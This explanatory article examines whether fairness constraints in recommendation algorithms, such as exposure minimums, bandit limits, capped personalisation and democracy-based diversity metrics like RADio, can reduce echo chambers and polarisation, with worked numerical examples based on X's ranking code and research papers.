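# Fairness in recommendation algorithms as a remedy for echo chambers and polarising content

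## How feeds are ranked, and what echo chambers, polarisation and fairness mean

A recommendation algorithm, or recommender, is software that scores candidate items for each user, then selects and orders the ones to show. Recommenders fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter). *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) reports that recommended content makes up the overwhelming majority of what people consume on modern platforms. Most recommenders use engagement-based ranking, which orders items by their predicted engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, platforms favour this measure because it tracks the attention they sell to advertisers.

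Critics argue that this way of ranking narrows the range of opinion people meet and gives hostile posts an advantage. Some propose fairness as a remedy, meaning a ranking that treats viewpoints, creators or audiences more evenly. People disagree about whether this would work, partly because the terms have more than one meaning. "Fair" may mean fair to the reader or to the writer, and "polarisation" may mean that people disagree or that they dislike each other.

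### From candidate posts to a sorted feed

X shows most clearly how a feed is produced, because the company has published much of its code, first in March 2023 and again in 2025 and 2026. Narayanan (2023), in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, judged that the first release was a standard engagement-prediction algorithm, like those of most major platforms.

When a user opens X's "For You" feed, the software first gathers candidate posts, about 1,700 in the 2025 version examined in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest from a search across the whole platform. According to the notes to X's code (X, 2026), a model turns the user's past activity into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts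 the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

Next comes prediction. For each remaining post a model estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

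score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights, so a post that seems likely to annoy the user ranks lower. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the positive weights that X published in August 2026: about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply or a quotation, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. These weights multiply forecasts about one user, not the likes and replies a post has already collected.

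Suppose the model compares two posts for the same reader, and only three actions matter.

| Post | Chance of a like (weight 0.5) | Chance of a reply (weight 5) | Chance of a repost (weight 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.170 |
| Political jibe | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.335 |

The reader is four times as likely to like the photograph, yet the jibe scores about twice as high. If a reply counted for no more than a like, the photograph would score 0.125 and the jibe 0.065 on the same predictions. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes predicting reactions, which is forecasting, from setting the weights, which is the platform's judgement about what each reaction is worth. X's list of predicted actions has a single entry for replies, so a furious reply and a grateful one count the same.

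Changing the weights does not always change a feed much. X's 2023 code gave a reply a weight of 13.5, compared with 5 in the August 2026 figures. When Li and Gao put the new weights into their reconstruction of the 2023 system and ran it on posts from the 2024 American election, the order of posts barely changed (the correlation between the old and new orderings was 0.995). The August figures may already be out of date, because X's owner announced two further changes to the recommender in October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

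Finally, the software sorts the posts by score, keeps the top of the list and inserts advertisements. X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so it can't account for whether the list as a whole is one-sided. Viewpoint diversity, the spread of distinct positions on an issue within what a user sees, therefore has to come from another step. X does lower the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, but that doesn't ensure a range of views, because different authors can share the same opinion.

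Outsiders know these steps but cannot reproduce a real user's feed. Bekavac and Mayer found thirteen places where the 2025 code relies on models, services, lists or settings that X had not released, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The later code relies more on a trained model. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg argues that any political slant is now in that model and that reading the code will not reveal it.

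### Echo chambers, filter bubbles and two kinds of polarisation

An echo chamber is a setting in which a person sees almost only views that match their own. A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a person sees, caused by personalisation. People often use the terms interchangeably, but either can occur without the other. Someone who follows only accounts loyal to their own party and reads them in a chronological feed (newest posts first, no prediction of engagement) is in an echo chamber that a recommender didn't cause. If personalisation narrows a person's video feed to baking and sailing, they are in a filter bubble that contains no politics.

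A new ranking rule can remove the cause of a filter bubble, but if users have made their own echo chamber, it can only insert posts they never asked for. Filter bubbles and echo chambers can also reinforce each other. Logé (2025), in *Looking for Fairness in Recommender Systems*, describes a loop in which a user sees posts from one political perspective and engages with them more, which leads the model to supply more of the same, perhaps in a stronger form. How often this happens has to be measured, and the answer depends partly on how an echo chamber is defined. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, report that the field has no single agreed definition. Some studies look at who has ties to whom, others at what people see, and others at what they think, and their conclusions vary accordingly.

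Polarisation is a feature of a population. Wang and colleagues describe it as the separation of people into distinct, often opposing camps with little middle ground. The camps may disagree about issues such as tax, abortion or vaccines. Affective polarisation, by contrast, is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and how warmly they feel towards the other. People can disagree about policy and stay on good terms, or loathe the other party while agreeing with much of its programme. A remedy for disagreement may therefore do nothing for hostility, or the reverse, and people in a democracy might reasonably want less hostility without wanting less disagreement.

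### Reading a feeling thermometer

Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer, a survey question in which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A voter who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 points. Some studies report this gap, while others report only the rating of the other party. The choice matters because the gap can also shrink when people cool towards their own party.

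Researchers often convert results into standard deviations to compare them across different questions. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. The standardised effect is the difference in average answers between the group that got the new feed and the group that did not, divided by the standard deviation. If thermometer ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.03 standard deviations is 0.75 points. If ratings also follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile.

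An average effect of 0.03 standard deviations is very small, and modest experiments are unlikely to detect it. A simple trial needs roughly 17,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size at the conventional threshold of significance, so a null result from a few hundred volunteers is weak evidence that there is no effect. The average also doesn't show how many people changed. Everyone might have shifted very slightly, or 3 per cent of people might have shifted by a whole standard deviation while nobody else shifted at all.

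### Fair to whom?

Logé separates three parties with a stake in a recommender: users who want suggestions, creators who want an audience, and society at large. User-side fairness concerns the range and quality of what each user sees. It fails when the feed shows someone only a narrow range of opinion, or when the model predicts badly for a minority of users and so shows them worse posts than everyone else. Creator-side fairness concerns how visibility is divided among creators. De Pasquale and colleagues note that popular creators tend to become more popular, because early engagement leads to promotion, which brings more engagement, while newcomers struggle to be seen.

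Fairness towards society is the hardest kind to define. Logé is concerned with collective opinion, social behaviour and political decisions, which affect even people who never open the app. The public can end up badly informed even if no individual reader or creator has a complaint, and it is far from obvious what an engineer should measure to detect this.

Diversity and fairness overlap but are different. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, observe that methods for diversifying a list still aim only to serve the user, who may be bored or badly served by ten near-identical results. Fairness in their sense is owed to the items themselves, and it can apply even when it makes the list slightly less useful to the user.

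Creators compete for exposure, which is the visibility an item receives, weighted by its position in the list. The survey *Fair ranking* (2022) notes that users often start at the top and stop once they find something satisfactory, so many of them may never see a post in tenth place. One natural weight for a position is therefore the share of users who look that far.

Singh and Joachims give an example with six job applicants, three men and three women. An applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would find that applicant relevant: 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 for the men, and 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75 for the women. Sorting by relevance puts the men in the top three places. Under a standard formula, exposure falls from 1 in first place to 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and finally 0.36. The men therefore average 0.71 and the women 0.39, about 45 per cent less exposure for a difference of 0.03 in average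 relevance. (The paper gives the shortfall as 30 per cent, but its formula yields the larger figure.) The women have 49 per cent of the total relevance but only about 36 per cent of the exposure.

The result would be the same even if every one of those relevance figures were exactly right, because it comes from sorting. De Pasquale and colleagues conclude more generally that better prediction alone will not resolve such inequalities. These inequalities may grow over time, since items near the top collect more clicks and the model learns from those clicks. Whether the inequality is unfair is a separate question, because a creator whose posts are a little more relevant may feel that they earned first place.

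When feeds are personalised, a platform can give opposing viewpoints equal exposure overall while every user is in an echo chamber. This would happen on a platform with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users if each side saw only its own posts. Measured by total exposure, creator-side fairness between the viewpoints would be perfect. Anyone who proposes fairness as a remedy for echo chambers therefore has to say whether it applies to each user's list or to the platform's totals.

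### What a change in ranking could change

To judge whether fairer ranking works, we need to compare a specific ranking rule with the rule it would replace and measure which outcomes change, by how much and for whom. Four outcomes should be kept separate: what people see (exposure), what they believe (belief), how they feel about political opponents (feeling), and what creators choose to produce (supply).

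Improving one of these does not necessarily improve the others. If a feed doubled the number of posts from the other side, but the added posts were that side's most contemptuous ones, readers could end up feeling colder towards it than before. A reader may accept a correction about crime figures without thinking better of the party that supplied it. A feed that demoted insults from all sides might warm readers' feelings towards the other side without changing the mix of viewpoints they see.

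Supply is the easiest of the four to overlook. De Pasquale and colleagues note that creators drift towards the formats and topics that draw engagement. A new ranking rule across a whole platform might therefore change what they write over time. An experiment that reorders the feeds of a few thousand volunteers cannot measure this effect, because creators keep writing for everyone else. Such a trial could understate the benefit of a rule that rewards civility, and could also miss the ways creators would learn to game it.

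The proposals differ over which of these outcomes to aim for. Advocates of exposure constraints would guarantee every viewpoint a minimum amount of visibility. Others hold that the right mix of news depends on what one thinks democracy is for, and would choose the kind of diversity accordingly. Supporters of bridging-based ranking would favour posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. Some expect little from any new formula until platforms stop earning money from engagement. Sceptics doubt that ranking is the main cause of echo chambers or polarisation. Within these groups, people also disagree about whether legislators, users or the platforms should decide.

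## The case for guaranteeing every viewpoint some exposure

Supporters of exposure constraints want recommenders to give every viewpoint a minimum amount of visibility, even when the software predicts that the user would prefer something else. De Pasquale and colleagues take an engineering approach, treating a recommender and its users as a feedback loop. They argue that a loop built to maximise engagement drives opinions apart unless the ranking rule constrains it. *Controlling Polarization in Personalization* (2019), by Celis, Kapoor and colleagues, proposes an earlier form of the idea. They let users limit the mix from which the software picks their news, and tested the method on conservative and liberal articles.

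There is also an argument on behalf of speakers. Singh and Joachims point out that although anyone can publish online, it remains an open question whether their speech reaches the people who would like to hear it.

### How small differences of opinion could grow

De Pasquale and colleagues start from a simple model. Each user has an opinion on one issue, which they write as a number x between 0 and 1. At each step the recommender shows the user an item whose stance, r, is also a number between 0 and 1, and the user's opinion moves part of the way towards it:

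x(t+1) = (1 − α) · x(t) + α · r(t)

α measures the influence of a single item. If α is 0.1, the user's opinion moves a tenth of the way towards the item they have just seen. A recommender designed for engagement, on the assumption that people engage with what they agree with, shows an item at 1 to every user whose opinion is above 0.5 and an item at 0 to everyone else.

Two users who start close together, at 0.55 and 0.45, move to 0.595 and 0.405 after the first item. After ten items they are at about 0.84 and 0.16, so the gap between them has grown from 0.10 to 0.69. If the process continues, they end up close to 1 and 0. The recommender's predictions for both users are correct at every step, so better prediction would not prevent this.

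One remedy is to make some recommendations random. Suppose 20 per cent of items have a stance drawn evenly from the whole range, so their average is 0.5. The user who started at 0.55 then sees items with an average stance of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and drifts towards 0.9 instead of 1. The other user drifts towards 0.1. After ten steps, their expected opinions are about 0.78 and 0.22.

The expected gap has still widened, from 0.10 to 0.56, but more slowly than before and towards a ceiling of 0.8 instead of 1. The ceiling is 1 minus the random share, so in this model only a completely random feed would close the gap. These figures apply to users who stay on their own side of 0.5. Someone who starts very near the middle may cross it, and the recommender then pulls them the other way. A user at 0.51 has about an 8 per cent chance of crossing at the first step.

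De Pasquale and colleagues ran a version of this model with 100 users over 30 steps, repeating it 200 times at each level of randomness. More random content reduced both polarisation and engagement. They regard random selection as crude because many of the items will not interest the user. A better recommender would select items that offer another viewpoint but suit the user in other respects, such as a well-made video on a subject they already follow.

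### Writing the guarantee into the ranking

To turn this into a rule, De Pasquale and colleagues measure how much of each viewpoint a user's list contains. For user u and viewpoint G, exposure is the sum over all positions k in the list:

Exposure(u, G) = Σ π(k) × [1 if the item at position k expresses G, otherwise 0]

The weight π(k) is the chance that the user looks at position k. The rule requires Exposure(u, G) ≥ ε for every viewpoint G, where ε is a set minimum. Among the lists that comply, the recommender picks the one with the highest predicted utility, which is the sum of each item's predicted score multiplied by the weight of its position.

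Suppose a feed has three slots with weights 1, 0.63 and 0.5. Three posts from side A have predicted scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for a particular reader, and the best post from side B scores 0.6. A recommender that ranks by score alone shows only posts from side A.

| Order shown | Exposure of side B | Predicted utility | Cost compared with A, A, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 0 | 1.754 | none |
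| A, A, B | 0.50 | 1.704 | 2.85% |
| A, B, A | 0.63 | 1.678 | 4.33% |
| B, A, A | 1.00 | 1.567 | 10.66% |

Giving B's post the first half-unit of exposure lowers the ranking's exposure-weighted score only slightly, because the post it replaces scores just 0.1 more. Moving it higher means overtaking posts that lead it by 0.2 and then by 0.3. If B's best post scored 0.1 instead of 0.6, putting it even in third place would lower the ranking's score by 17 per cent.

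Singh and Joachims found the same pattern with their six job applicants. Giving men and women equal average exposure lowered the ranking's utility by only about 0.4 per cent, because the applicants' scores were so close. They then considered women with scores of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The rule ignores relevance, so it would produce the same ranking as before, but this would now reduce utility by roughly a fifth. An exposure guarantee therefore reduces utility much less for mildly partisan readers than for those with no interest in the other side, who are also the readers in the deepest echo chambers.

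A minimum may also fall between two rows of the table. If the rule requires 0.565, the order A, A, B gives B too little exposure and A, B, A gives it more than necessary. The recommender can choose between the two orders at random with equal probability, which gives B an average exposure of 0.565 for a loss of about 3.6 per cent.

Finding the best lottery for a real feed looks hopeless at first, because ten posts can appear in more than 3.6 million orders and twenty posts in more than two quintillion. Singh and Joachims avoid searching through them. Instead of choosing an order, their method chooses the probability that each post lands in each position. For the coin toss above, the probabilities are these:

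| Post (predicted score) | First | Second | Third | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A (0.8) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A (0.7) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B (0.6) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 1 because each post must go somewhere, and every column does too because each position holds one post. Mathematicians call such a table a doubly stochastic matrix. An ordinary ranking is the special case in which every entry is 0 or 1. Allowing fractions makes the problem manageable. Utility and exposure are now both sums of the entries multiplied by fixed numbers, so finding the best table is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

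The recommender still has to show the reader a single ranking. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, any doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted mixture of ordinary rankings. The software calculates this mixture and draws one ranking at random, using the weights as probabilities. A mixture for n posts needs at most (n − 1)² + 1 rankings, or 82 for ten posts.

Such a lottery guarantees exposure only on average. If the minimum were 0.25, the solution that loses the least relevance would be a coin toss between A, A, A and A, A, B, and half the lists would contain nothing from side B. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same results. This makes sense for job applicants, who care about their total visibility, but in a news feed it could mean that, for a given set of posts, half the readers never see side B.

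Live feeds must also produce a list almost immediately. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a shortcut that sets an exposure target for a longer period, such as a week, and raises the score of any post whose group has fallen behind schedule, in proportion to the shortfall. If a viewpoint should have had 10 units of exposure by Wednesday and has had 7, its posts get a bonus proportional to 3. Later work derived this method from the constrained ranking problem itself, so it has a mathematical justification. It would suit a system like X's, which scores each post separately.

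Spreading the requirement over time also reduces the loss of relevance, because the recommender can favour a group's posts when users want them anyway. A news service might meet its target for political stories during an election campaign and show fewer afterwards. But a reader whose recommendations are balanced over a month may still see a one-sided selection in the week before a vote.

### Who sees less of what they wanted

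In practice, a recommender learns each reader's preferences by trial and error, rather than knowing them in advance as assumed so far. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The software repeatedly chooses items to show, observes whether the reader clicks, and shifts towards the kinds of item that have drawn clicks most often. Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, trace one-sided feeds to this process. As the software's estimates of a reader's preferences become more certain, it concentrates nearly all its choices on one group of content.

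The proposed solution sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of showing each group at every step of the learning. Suppose articles lean either Republican or Democratic and neither group may exceed 75 per cent. A Republican's feed will then be at least 25 per cent Democratic-leaning, but the software can still choose the Democratic-leaning articles this reader is most likely to enjoy. The faster of its two algorithms usually selects the mix that looks best within the limits, but occasionally tries another permitted mix to keep learning, and does so less often over time.

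In their simulations, requiring 25 per cent of recommendations to come from the group a user did not prefer lowered the average reward by only 0.025, or about 3 per cent. The best article from the preferred group earned an average reward of 0.82, and the best from the other group earned 0.72. They also built a test from the ratings of 21 news readers, using topics such as science and sport in place of political leanings. They assumed that readers got nothing from topics they had not chosen to read, and under the tightest limits their algorithms did little better than picking articles at random within the rules.

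*Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (2018) describes choosing the limits as an important open problem, and notes that asking users may not always be feasible or desirable. In *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2023) object to fixed limits altogether, because a regulator would have to decide how the minimum for fashion compares with the minimum for world events, and might force on everyone content that nobody wants.

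One proposal is a cap on personalisation that adjusts to the audience. Each user's probability of seeing a category must be at least γ times the average across all users, where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the platform may personalise fully, and at γ = 1 everyone gets the same mix. If no one on the platform sees a category, the rule doesn't require the platform to show it to anyone.

Borgs and colleagues arrived at this rule after showing what was wrong with a simpler one, which keeps each user's mix within a fixed distance of the average. The table applies their formulas to a platform where 70 per cent of users want only content A and 30 per cent want only content B.

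| Rule | What the majority sees | What the minority sees | B's share of all views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full personalisation | 100% A | 100% B | 30% |
| Every mix within 20 percentage points of the average | 100% A | 71% A, 29% B | 9% |
| Every user gets at least half the average (γ = 0.5) | 85% A, 15% B | 35% A, 65% B | 30% |

Under the distance rule, the platform loses least by changing the feeds of the smaller group. The majority gives up nothing, while the minority loses most of the content it came for and creators of content B lose more than two-thirds of their audience. Borgs and colleagues call this a tyranny of the majority. A diversity rule can make things worse for the viewpoint it was meant to protect.

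Unwanted content makes up about 21 per cent of all views under either rule, but the cap splits it equally between the two camps. Individual members of the minority still see more of it, because there are fewer of them. Borgs and colleagues also tried the cap on film preferences drawn from 58 people's ratings, though they acknowledge that filter bubbles are less worrying in film than in political news. Fans of romance and fans of thrillers kept distinct feeds until γ reached about 0.9, and the loss of utility was small.

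The cap guarantees less exposure for viewpoints with smaller audiences, which is a weakness if every viewpoint is meant to get some. At γ = 0.5, a position that accounts for 2 per cent of views is guaranteed only one item in a hundred in each person's feed. Fixed limits protect small viewpoints better, but somebody has to decide which ones deserve protection. Neither rule distinguishes a persecuted minority from a hate group, a problem that Borgs and colleagues leave for future work.

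### Fair totals with separate audiences

De Pasquale and colleagues also apply exposure minimums to creators. They argue that creators who get too little attention stop producing, which leaves even the users who liked them with nothing to watch. The minimum applies to a creator's average exposure across all users.

In one example, there are two large groups of 100 users each, one small group of 10, and three creators. The large groups prefer Creator 1, the small group prefers Creator 2, and nobody much likes Creator 3. When each user sees only their favourite, Creator 2 reaches 10 of the 210 users, or about 5 per cent. Creators in the example tend to leave if their exposure is below 10 per cent, so Creator 2 leaves. The small group's best remaining option is Creator 1, whose relevance to them is 0.2, compared with 0.9 for Creator 2.

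A guaranteed minimum can prevent this, which supports De Pasquale and colleagues' broader claim that fairness can improve a platform's performance over time. But it is wasteful in this case, because by their figures, giving every creator 10 per cent of the exposure lowers immediate utility by about 13 per cent, and more than three-quarters of that loss comes from showing people Creator 3. A guarantee of opportunity, which sets each creator's minimum in proportion to how much users want their work, can keep Creator 2 without promoting Creator 3. De Pasquale and colleagues add, however, that Creator 3 might be the only one who expresses a certain viewpoint, in which case an unconditional minimum could be worth the lost utility.

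None of this ensures that anyone sees an opposing view. On the platform described earlier, where equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users see only their own side's posts, even a rule requiring exactly equal exposure for the two sides would not require any feed to change. The linear program that De Pasquale and colleagues set out in full uses the average across users, so on its own it would leave this platform completely segregated.

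*Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) develops separate measures for these situations. One compares a group's exposure across all users with its target, another does so for each user, and a third for each group of users. If the target is an even split, the platform-wide measure is zero in the example above, meaning perfect fairness, while the other two show a large departure from the target. The paper illustrates the danger with a job site that recommends Black candidates mainly to Black-owned businesses and white candidates mainly to white employers. Both sets of employers could have enough applicants even though the site has segregated those applicants by race.

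If every user's list gives side B at least 0.5 units, the platform's average must also be at least 0.5, so a minimum for each user guarantees one for creators. The reverse isn't true, so breaking up echo chambers requires the stricter, per-user minimum. The argument about speakers doesn't support going that far, because Singh and Joachims are concerned with access to *willing* listeners, which excludes a left-wing user who would rather not read right-wing posts.

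### What has to be true for the guarantee to work

Most of the evidence for this position comes from simulations. De Pasquale and colleagues say their simulations are intentionally simple and the field lacks validated models of how users and recommenders affect each other. The case therefore depends heavily on whether its assumptions hold for real people, starting with the assumption that a platform can identify a post's viewpoint.

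A language model can largely identify where a video sits on the ordinary left–right scale. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a model rate YouTube videos from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), using instructions that produced ratings with a 0.92 correlation with human ones. Conspiratorial or extreme material was harder to identify. Human judges agreed with only 62 per cent of the model's flags, and they agreed only moderately with one another. This gap is serious because the harm in political content often lies in how a video frames its subject. A rule based on political lean alone would accept a conspiracy film as readily as a careful argument from the same side.

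Whoever writes the labels also decides how many viewpoints there are. The three slots in the ranking example provide 2.13 units of exposure in total, too little to give five viewpoints 0.5 units each, so somebody must lower the minimum, merge some positions or leave some out. Logé proposes to avoid labels by using the numbers a recommender already has for each item. Her method replaces the item most similar to the rest of the list with a less similar one, and repeats this until the list is varied enough. She has not yet tested it, and a list that combined one party's propaganda with items about baking and sailing might well count as varied enough.

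Ghasemian and colleagues also show how hard it is to improve on an existing feed. They took 9,848 stretches of real YouTube viewing by 97 Americans and had three language models reorder the 30 videos that YouTube recommended at the end of each. In their main results, which concern right-leaning viewing, models instructed only to match the person's history ranked a video that shared the person's leaning above one that didn't 59 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent in YouTube's own order. When the researchers also asked for a wider range of views and less extreme material, that figure fell by 13 to 24 percentage points.

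With the wider range, the models' lists lost most of their extra relevance but remained at least as relevant as YouTube's. Even with this loss, their top ten videos were not measurably more politically diverse than YouTube's. A request in a prompt is weaker than a guaranteed minimum, so this doesn't show that a strict constraint would fail, but it suggests that the existing feed may already have some of the diversity such a constraint is meant to provide. No viewer saw the reordered lists, so the study cannot show how people would have responded.

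The feedback model also assumes that people engage with what they agree with, though De Pasquale and colleagues concede that people sometimes engage with posts that offend or enrage them. Where that is common, an engagement-based feed may already contain many opposing posts, and guaranteeing a minimum amount of exposure would change little. Their formula for engagement multiplies the user's opinion by the item's stance, so it gives zero engagement when a user at 0 sees an item at 0, even though the two agree entirely. The simulated trade-off is therefore a poor guide to how much engagement a real platform would lose.

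*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports simulations and an experiment in which people used a small news platform built for the study. The researchers compared a neutral ranking with one that combined strong personalisation and a strong reward for active engagement, and concluded that this combination amplifies extremism and polarisation. The experiment tested the two features together, and the researchers relied on simulations to separate their effects. The results support the claim that engagement-driven ranking can polarise, but the experiment didn't test whether guaranteeing every viewpoint a minimum level of exposure would reduce polarisation.

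The most doubtful assumption is that seeing an item pulls a person's opinion towards it. *Linking theory and empirics* (2021) reports earlier modelling in which personalisation could either increase or reduce polarisation, depending on the modellers' assumptions about how people form opinions. Suppose users in the example above ignore any item more than 0.5 away from their own opinion. With 20 per cent random content, the user who started at 0.55 then drifts towards about 0.97 instead of 0.9, because they disregard the items that would have held them back. If opposing views sometimes push people further away, extra exposure could even increase polarisation.

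De Pasquale and colleagues warn that varied recommendations may have little effect on users who talk mainly to like-minded friends, and they favour recommenders that take account of a user's social network. Their basic model leaves out social influence. It also has no term for how people feel about their opponents, so it cannot predict any change in affective polarisation.

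## The case for choosing news diversity by democratic purpose

Anyone writing an exposure constraint must first decide which viewpoints count and how much of each to show. Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam argued in 2019 that this decision depends on what role the news should play in a democracy. People who disagree about democracy will therefore want different feeds, and each can reasonably call their own diverse.

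In *Recommenders with a mission* (2020), Vrijenhoek, Möller, Helberger and colleagues turned this argument into a set of measurements. They object that computer scientists usually define diversity as dissimilarity between items, a definition that applies as well to songs or online dating as to news and has no basis in democratic theory. Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, in *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* (2023), agree that the kind of diversity people care about often depends on how they think democracy should work.

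### One reader, one story, four feeds

Helberger describes four models of democracy, and each would lead an editor to build a different feed for the same reader. For example, the reader might mostly follow football, lean left and like short, simple articles, and the government might have just proposed raising the state pension age.

The liberal model of democracy assumes that citizens know best what they need and have few democratic duties between elections. A news service following this model gives a football fan mostly football, written in the style they like. It must still report prominent issues, such as a pension proposal, but the reader is free to ignore them. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say it is perfectly acceptable under this model for someone to consume mainly cat videos and celebrity news, if that is their own choice.

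Citizens have more duties in the participatory model, because a community needs its members to take part. Everyone sees the pension story, though not necessarily the same article. Our reader might get a short, sympathetic explainer on what the change would mean for them and how to respond to the consultation, while an economist gets a long analysis. Opinions appear roughly in proportion to their support in society.

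An editor who followed the deliberative model would also show everyone the story, but give the competing positions equal space, including any with little support. The aim is for citizens to reason their way towards agreement, so the editor would choose calm articles with plenty of background. The left-leaning football fan would see a decent argument for working longer.

Supporters of the critical model think that calm and balance favour people who already have power. Their feed might open with an angry first-person piece by a roofer whose knees gave out at 55, and it would give most space to opinions that mainstream coverage neglects. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), in *RADio*, rule out hate speech and conspiracy theories even in this model. That partly answers the question Borgs and colleagues left open, how to tell a persecuted minority from a hate group, although somebody still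 has to apply the distinction.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues do not consider any of the four models better than the others. They want each media company to choose one in discussion with its editors, or to adapt one to its own mission.

Choosing news diversity by democratic purpose gives editors a lot of power over readers, who may not know that their news service is designed around a theory of democracy. Defenders can reply that every feed reflects such a theory, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues say that most current recommenders follow the liberal model inadvertently. Human editors also don't necessarily offer a narrower choice. In an audit of Apple News cited by Bengani and colleagues, three sources supplied over 45 per cent of the stories in the section chosen by an algorithm, compared with 24 per cent in the section chosen by people. Vrijenhoek and colleagues also say that any recommender that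 promotes one kind of voice over another should be open to audit. These replies are more convincing for a newspaper, whose readers can switch to another, than for a social platform with few rivals and no editorial mission.

### Turning a purpose into a number

The Amsterdam group proposed five measures. Calibration measures how closely recommendations match the topics and difficulty of a reader's past reading. Fragmentation measures how much the news events shown to different readers differ. Activation measures the emotional strength of the articles, representation measures the mix of viewpoints, and alternative voices measures the presence of people from minority groups.

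RADio, a framework first published in 2022, expresses all five as distances between two distributions, one for the recommendations and one for whatever they are compared with. Zero means the two are identical, and 1 means they have nothing in common. Whether a high score is good depends on the model, and the table shows what each model requires.

| Measure | Recommendations compared with | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
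|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | The reader's history | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (difficulty) | The reader's history | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | Other readers' recommendations | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | The available articles | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | The available articles, or a chosen target | – | Proportional | Equal | Inverse |
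| Alternative voices | The available articles | – | Medium | – | High |

The distance comes from the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It relies on entropy, which measures in bits how hard it is to guess the category of an article picked at random. An even split between two sides has an entropy of 1 bit, and a list entirely from one side has an entropy of 0. If P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average and H is entropy, then:

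H(P) = −Σ P(x) · log₂ P(x)

JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ H(P) − ½ H(Q)

Suppose the available articles are split 50/50 between side A and side B, but the recommendations are split 80/20. The average of the two is 65/35, which has an entropy of 0.934 bits. The 50/50 split has an entropy of 1 bit, and the 80/20 split has 0.722 bits. The divergence is the entropy of the average minus half of each of these, or 0.934 − 0.500 − 0.361 = 0.073 bits. RADio reports the square root, 0.27, because the square root follows the ordinary rules of distance. For example, going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

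RADio also weights articles by their position in the list. It gives the first article a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on, then calculates each side's share of the total weight. If only one of five articles is from side B, the score depends heavily on where that article appears.

| Position of side B's article | Side B's share | Divergence (bits) | RADio score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored (no rank weighting) | 20% | 0.073 | 0.27 |
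| First | 44% | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| Fifth | 9% | 0.159 | 0.40 |

A list with one article from side B and four from side A looks almost perfectly balanced if side B's article comes first. That is reasonable if most readers stop after one or two articles, but misleading for someone who reads all five.

The choice of target matters just as much, because the same list can be ideal or badly skewed depending on what the news is for. Suppose instead that 80 per cent of the available articles take side A, and that the recommendations, before rank weighting, have the same 80/20 split. They score 0, a perfect match, against a proportional target, which suits the participatory model. They score 0.27 against the deliberative model's equal split, and 0.53 against the critical model's target, which inverts the proportions to 20/80.

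### What the scores can miss

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tried the framework on records of what people read on Microsoft's news site in 2019. They compared four recommenders based on neural networks with a list of the most popular articles and a random selection. All six scored between 0.88 and 0.94 on fragmentation, far from the common agenda that the participatory and deliberative models require.

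Random selection scored highest on alternative voices, at 0.070, compared with 0.036 to 0.041 for the neural recommenders, although a random draw doesn't favour minorities. The score measures how far a list departs from the available articles, but not in which direction, so a list with unusually few minority voices can score as high as one with unusually many. Activation has the same limitation, so a very calm list and a very angry one may get the same score. Vrijenhoek and colleagues' original versions of both measures included direction. Anyone using RADio for the critical model would need to check direction separately.

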